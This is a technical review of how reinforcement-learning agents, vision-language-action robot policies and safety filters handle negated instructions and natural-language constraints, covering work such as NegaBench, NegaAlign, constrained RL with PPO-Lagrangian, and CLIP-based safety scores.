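The Atari network ignored the instruction and scored well above 1 only because it reached some object quickly. After training with six objects, it earned more than the matched network on ordinary test maps (2.87 against 1.80), so comparing rewards alone would have favoured the network that ignored the instruction.

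The two ResNet rows support the diagnosis. After full training, the agent did slightly better with deceptive negated instructions than with reliable ones, although the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. The same agent still did much better with reliable positive instructions than with deceptive ones (3.08 against 1.34), so the extra training had damaged only its use of "not". León and colleagues conclude that an overfitted network treats "not copper" as a single word for all the other training objects. They addressed this by setting aside some objects during training and keeping the version of the network that did best on those.

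The number of objects an agent needs thus depends on how it learns. Six were enough for a network whose filters lined up exactly with the squares of the grid, and 20 were enough for a ResNet that stopped training early. León and colleagues think that overfitting also explains why the earlier agent needed about 100, but that agent was in a 3D room, which differs from a grid in many other ways. Camera images have no squares for filters to line up with, so the result for six objects may not apply to robots.

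### Robots that pick the excluded object

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) can also struggle with negation, even though they are built on models whose training text contains many uses of "not". In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added phrases with "not" or "don't" to a simulated robot's instructions. The phrases ruled out only objects that were irrelevant to the task. A fine-tuned π0 succeeded on 22.2% of these tasks, compared with 47.6% of the original ones. Its gripper approached the right object in 71.9% of attempts, down from 99.0%, so the added words seem to have led it towards the wrong one.

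Language models have a related weakness in that they sometimes use words they were told to avoid. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests this with questions such as asking for the capital of France while forbidding the word "Paris". Across 40,000 answers, the model broke the rule 5% of the time when the question called only weakly for the forbidden word, and 44% of the time when it called for it strongly.

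Li and colleagues built NegaBench to measure how well robot policies follow exclusions. It has ten scenarios for a simulated two-armed robot, two for each of five kinds of exclusion. Each scenario pairs negated instructions with affirmative ones that require the same skills in the same scene, and the robot attempts each instruction 100 times. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot completes the task and respects every exclusion. The table shows how often π0.5 succeeded on negated instructions with each of four methods, and the last row shows how often it succeeded on affirmative ones.

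| Exclusion | Example | Affirmative training only | Joint training | Rewriting | NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "Place any food except the chips on the plate" | 3.5% | 77.8% | 52.0% | 77.5% |
| Attribute | "Pick up the drink that is not red" | 0.5% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Comparison | "Pick the cup but not the nearest one" | 7.0% | 81.0% | 25.5% | 78.0% |
| Destination | "Pick up the tomato but do not place it into the box" | 0% | 92.5% | 60.5% | 93.5% |
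| Combination | "Pick up a dumbbell, not the red one and not the biggest one" | 2.0% | 98.8% | 46.5% | 98.8% |
| Average, negated | | 2.60% | 88.60% | 55.70% | 88.45% |
| Average, affirmative | | 92.77% | 91.41% | 71.58% | 92.51% |

After training only on affirmative instructions, π0.5 followed 92.77% of affirmative instructions but only 2.60% of negated ones. The first result shows that it could do what the tasks required. A robot with that ability that chose at random between a permitted and a forbidden option would obey nearly half the time, so π0.5 must have gone for the option that the instruction named, as if "not" were missing.

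### How NegaAlign redirects the robot

The robot can already put fries on a plate, so it only has to connect "any food except the chips" with that skill. To create training data for NegaAlign, Li and colleagues wrote one or two affirmative instructions that satisfy each negated instruction ("place the fries on the plate") and one that it excludes ("place the chips on the plate"). They combined these sentences with camera images from existing demonstrations of the permitted tasks.

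The first is a set of small extra layers in the middle of the vision-language model. Each layer compresses the instruction into two short codes, one for its content and one for whether it is negated. From the content code, the layer predicts the content of a permitted instruction and works out the change Δh that each word's representation h needs. From the negation code it computes a gate g between 0 and 1:

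new h = h + g Δh

Training pushes g towards 1 for negated instructions and towards 0 for affirmative ones, which then pass through almost unchanged.

The second part changes how the model represents the image. The original model processes the same picture twice, once with "place the fries" and once with "place the chips". The image tokens that differ most between the two runs show where the choice of food matters. Training with the negated instruction moves those tokens towards their values under "place the fries". Li and colleagues added this part because they found that the instruction influenced the robot's movements almost entirely through the image tokens. When they stopped the image tokens from receiving information from the words, the robot planned nearly the same movements for permitted and excluded instructions.

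Both the image training and the gate were necessary. Without the image training, success on negated instructions fell to 21.35%. Without the gate, success on negated instructions stayed high at 86.65%, but success on affirmative instructions dropped to 40.52% because the layer altered those too.

### What the alternatives cost

Joint training is the most direct method. Li and colleagues recorded 800 demonstrations of negated instructions and trained each policy on these and the affirmative demonstrations together. For π0.5, this took about 180 hours and adjusted 467 million of the model's 3.7 billion parameters. NegaAlign took 4.6 hours, adjusted 11.6 million parameters and needed no new demonstrations. The two methods tied on π0.5, but joint training did better on the other policies, π0 (71.25% against 63.30%) and GR00T (68.85% against 57.75%). Demonstrations of negated tasks therefore still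 have some value, at least for policies that start out weaker.

In the rewriting method, a separate vision-language model used a view of the scene to turn each instruction into an affirmative command. It sometimes dropped the exclusion, turning "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate". It also rewrote affirmative instructions that needed no change, which lowered success on those by about 21 percentage points. The comparison puts this method at a disadvantage because the rewriting model was small, with 2 billion parameters, and was not trained on the benchmark's instructions, while the other two methods were. It still matched both of them on attributes such as colour. A larger model might do much better, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

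In tests on a physical robot arm, with 50 attempts at each of five household instructions, NegaAlign raised average success from 12.4% to 88.8%. When told to put a bowl in the microwave, but not the stainless-steel one, the robot succeeded 48 times, up from zero. It did worst when asked for a piece of tableware other than the knife, succeeding 37 times, up from 17. When someone asked for the knife, the robot handed it over in 21 of 25 attempts, so it had not simply learned to avoid the dangerous objects.

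### A test that "not red" as a name would pass

NegaAlign was trained and tested on the same negated instructions, 13 in simulation and five on the physical robot. Li and colleagues describe their aim as adapting a robot to a given set of negated instructions and report no results for any others, so it is unclear whether the robot learned what "not" means. For 11 of the 13 simulated instructions, training supplied only one permitted alternative. A robot could therefore learn "the drink that is not red" as another name for the green drink, the misreading that León and colleagues found, and still succeed on the test. Asking for the drink that is not green, or adding a yellow one, would be a simple check.

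The combined exclusions are also easier to follow than they look. In the dumbbell example, the red dumbbell is also the biggest, so a robot that obeys either half of the instruction obeys both. All the exclusions concern which object the robot chooses or where it puts it, and none forbids an event along the way, such as knocking over a glass while reaching for the fries.

### What a violation has to cost

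A follow-up paper, *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021), trained agents on prohibitions of this second kind, such as "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword". The agent earned +1 for reaching its goal, −1 for a step that broke the rule and −0.05 for any other step. Some tests used new prohibitions made from familiar words. For example, an agent might have to avoid orange lava when "orange" and "lava" had only described places to reach during training. Agents did better on unfamiliar instructions when one part of the network described the scene without access to the instruction and a separate, narrow part worked out the current goal. The researchers measured average reward, which does not show how often the agents broke the rule.

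The penalty also means that the agent trades off breaking the rule against taking a longer route. At these values, one forbidden step reduces the total reward as much as 20 ordinary ones, so the best policy is to cut across the grass if the way around is much longer than 20 steps.

The same trade-off arises between success and safety. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that succeeds in 95% of attempts but touches lava in 30%, or a detour that succeeds in 80% and touches lava in 2%. If a success is worth 1 and a violation costs p, the average scores are

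shortcut: 0.95 − 0.30p
detour: 0.80 − 0.02p

The two scores are equal when p is 0.15 / 0.28, or about 0.54. If the penalty for a violation is less than about 0.54 of the reward for a success, training favours the shortcut, even though it breaks the rule in nearly a third of attempts. With p at 0.5, for example, the shortcut scores 0.80 and the detour 0.79. A designer would have to choose p before knowing which routes the agent will find. A very high p is also risky, because an unskilled agent may then learn to stand still.

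Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a limit on violations instead of a price:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ h

J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost of violations and h the limit. One common algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts the penalty p automatically, raising it while average violations are above the limit and lowering it when they are below. With a limit of 10%, p would rise from zero until it passed 0.54 and the agent switched to the detour. Violations would then fall to 2%, and p would decrease.

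Because the limit applies to the average, the best policy in this example mixes the two routes. If the agent takes the shortcut in two attempts out of seven, it touches lava in exactly 10% of attempts and succeeds in about 84%. That satisfies the limit but is not what most people mean by "don't touch the lava". A limit of zero would rule out both routes.

### Constraints in people's own words

The limit and the cost still have to come from somewhere. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, had an agent work them out from sentences. In the grid version of their benchmark, HazardWorld, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key among patches of lava, water and grass. Online workers wrote 984 constraints of three kinds:

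- A budget limits how often something may happen, as when special shoes allow up to five steps on lava.
- A relation sets a distance, such as staying more than two steps away from water.
- A sequence makes something dangerous only after an earlier event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

Yang and colleagues split the agent into two networks, a constraint interpreter and a policy. From the prohibition and the agent's surroundings, the interpreter marks each visible square as forbidden or allowed and estimates how many violations the prohibition permits. It also has a memory for prohibitions that depend on earlier events, so it can start marking water as forbidden only after the agent has stepped on grass. The policy uses this map and a running count of violations to choose moves. The interpreter is trained first, on violations that the simulator records while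 an agent moves at random. After that, the interpreter identifies violations itself.

This division allows the agent to keep its understanding of constraints when the task changes. In one test, the key was worth −3 points instead of 3, and the simulator gave no penalties for violations. Across the benchmark, the agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. One alternative, which fed the sentence and the view into a single network, mostly failed to apply what it had learned about the constraints to the new task. The researchers could also impose two constraints at once by adding their maps together. But the new sentences expressed the same underlying constraints as in training, so the agent was mainly tested on new wording. Yang and colleagues also stress that performance on HazardWorld still needed much improvement.

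Their interpreter needed a simulator that could label the forbidden squares. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for such labels. The method trains a network on pairs of an attempt and a sentence that it violates, so that the two receive similar numerical representations. The network reports a violation when the representation of a new attempt is close enough to that of a sentence. Because it considers the whole attempt, it can handle rules that involve counting. Under one such rule, the agent has 10 health points, loses 3 each time it touches lava and must not die, so it can touch lava at most three times.

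A second part of the network spreads the cost over earlier steps. Under "Don't touch lava after you touch grass", stepping on grass breaks no rule but makes touching lava afterwards a violation, so that step can receive some of the cost. Agents trained this way had up to four times fewer violations than agents that received the true cost, because the learned cost gives them a signal before a violation, while the true cost arrives only when one occurs.

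Pretrained language models can supply costs without such training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), the models compare the constraint with a text description of the situation. They sometimes classify a risky but permitted action as a violation, which makes the agent more cautious than the rule requires. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes a similar step for agents that write text, turning a rule like "Do not reveal private data" into a cost.

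### Safety scores that miss the "not"

A robot or a car would have to detect violations from images, preferably before they happen. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried this in driving simulators with CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. They compared each frame with descriptions of good and bad driving, such as a car about to hit a barrier, and added the results to PPO-Lagrangian. In the hardest of three traffic settings, the share of attempts with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. It rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest setting and hardly changed in the middle one.

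Part of the gain in the hard setting may come from driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of attempts had no collisions and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. Tetteh and Fleming checked the scores step by step in a racing simulator, and none of the scores rose before a collision.

In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026), the same researchers tested what such a score responds to. They used four safe and four dangerous captions about a racing car, and scored images by how much better they matched the safe captions than the dangerous ones. The score fell by 0.53 standard deviations before collisions. When the researchers negated all four safe captions, it still fell by 0.51, so the word "not" made little difference to this judge, as with π0.5. When they used captions about unrelated scenes instead, the score rose. It therefore seems to measure whether the picture looks like a car on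 a racetrack, which it no longer does once the car veers off course.

Another option is to leave the policy alone and check its actions one at a time. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, point out that VLAs may ignore safety instructions unlike those in their training. Their filter takes the camera images, a written constraint and the movement that the policy proposes, and estimates the worst moment that will follow. It builds on this rule:

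V(s) = min { h(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }

Here h(s) is negative if state s breaks the constraint, and s′ is the state that action a leads to. The minimum keeps the worst value along the way, as in GenZ-LTL. Taking the maximum means assuming that the robot acts as safely as it can from then on. If V is negative, a violation has become unavoidable. When a proposed movement scores too low, the filter replaces it with the most similar movement rated safe.

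In simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table, a single filter reduced violations of many different constraints, and some of this improvement carried over to constraints it had not been trained on. Older filters of this type can guarantee safety, but only with an exact model of the robot and a precise definition of failure. A learned filter can assess a movement incorrectly, so Tabbara and colleagues require a safety margin above zero.

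A robot with a long list of rules also has to know which ones apply at the moment. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) trains a small network on hand-labelled examples to pick the rules relevant to a given task and scene. The method does not rely on similarity of meaning alone, because a rule can apply to a task without resembling it.

Even with the right rule, someone has to define h for the filter. This is simple for "stay away from the vase", where h can be a distance. Tabbara and colleagues note that it is much harder for rules against spilling a liquid, making a stack unstable or putting something heavy on a fragile surface.
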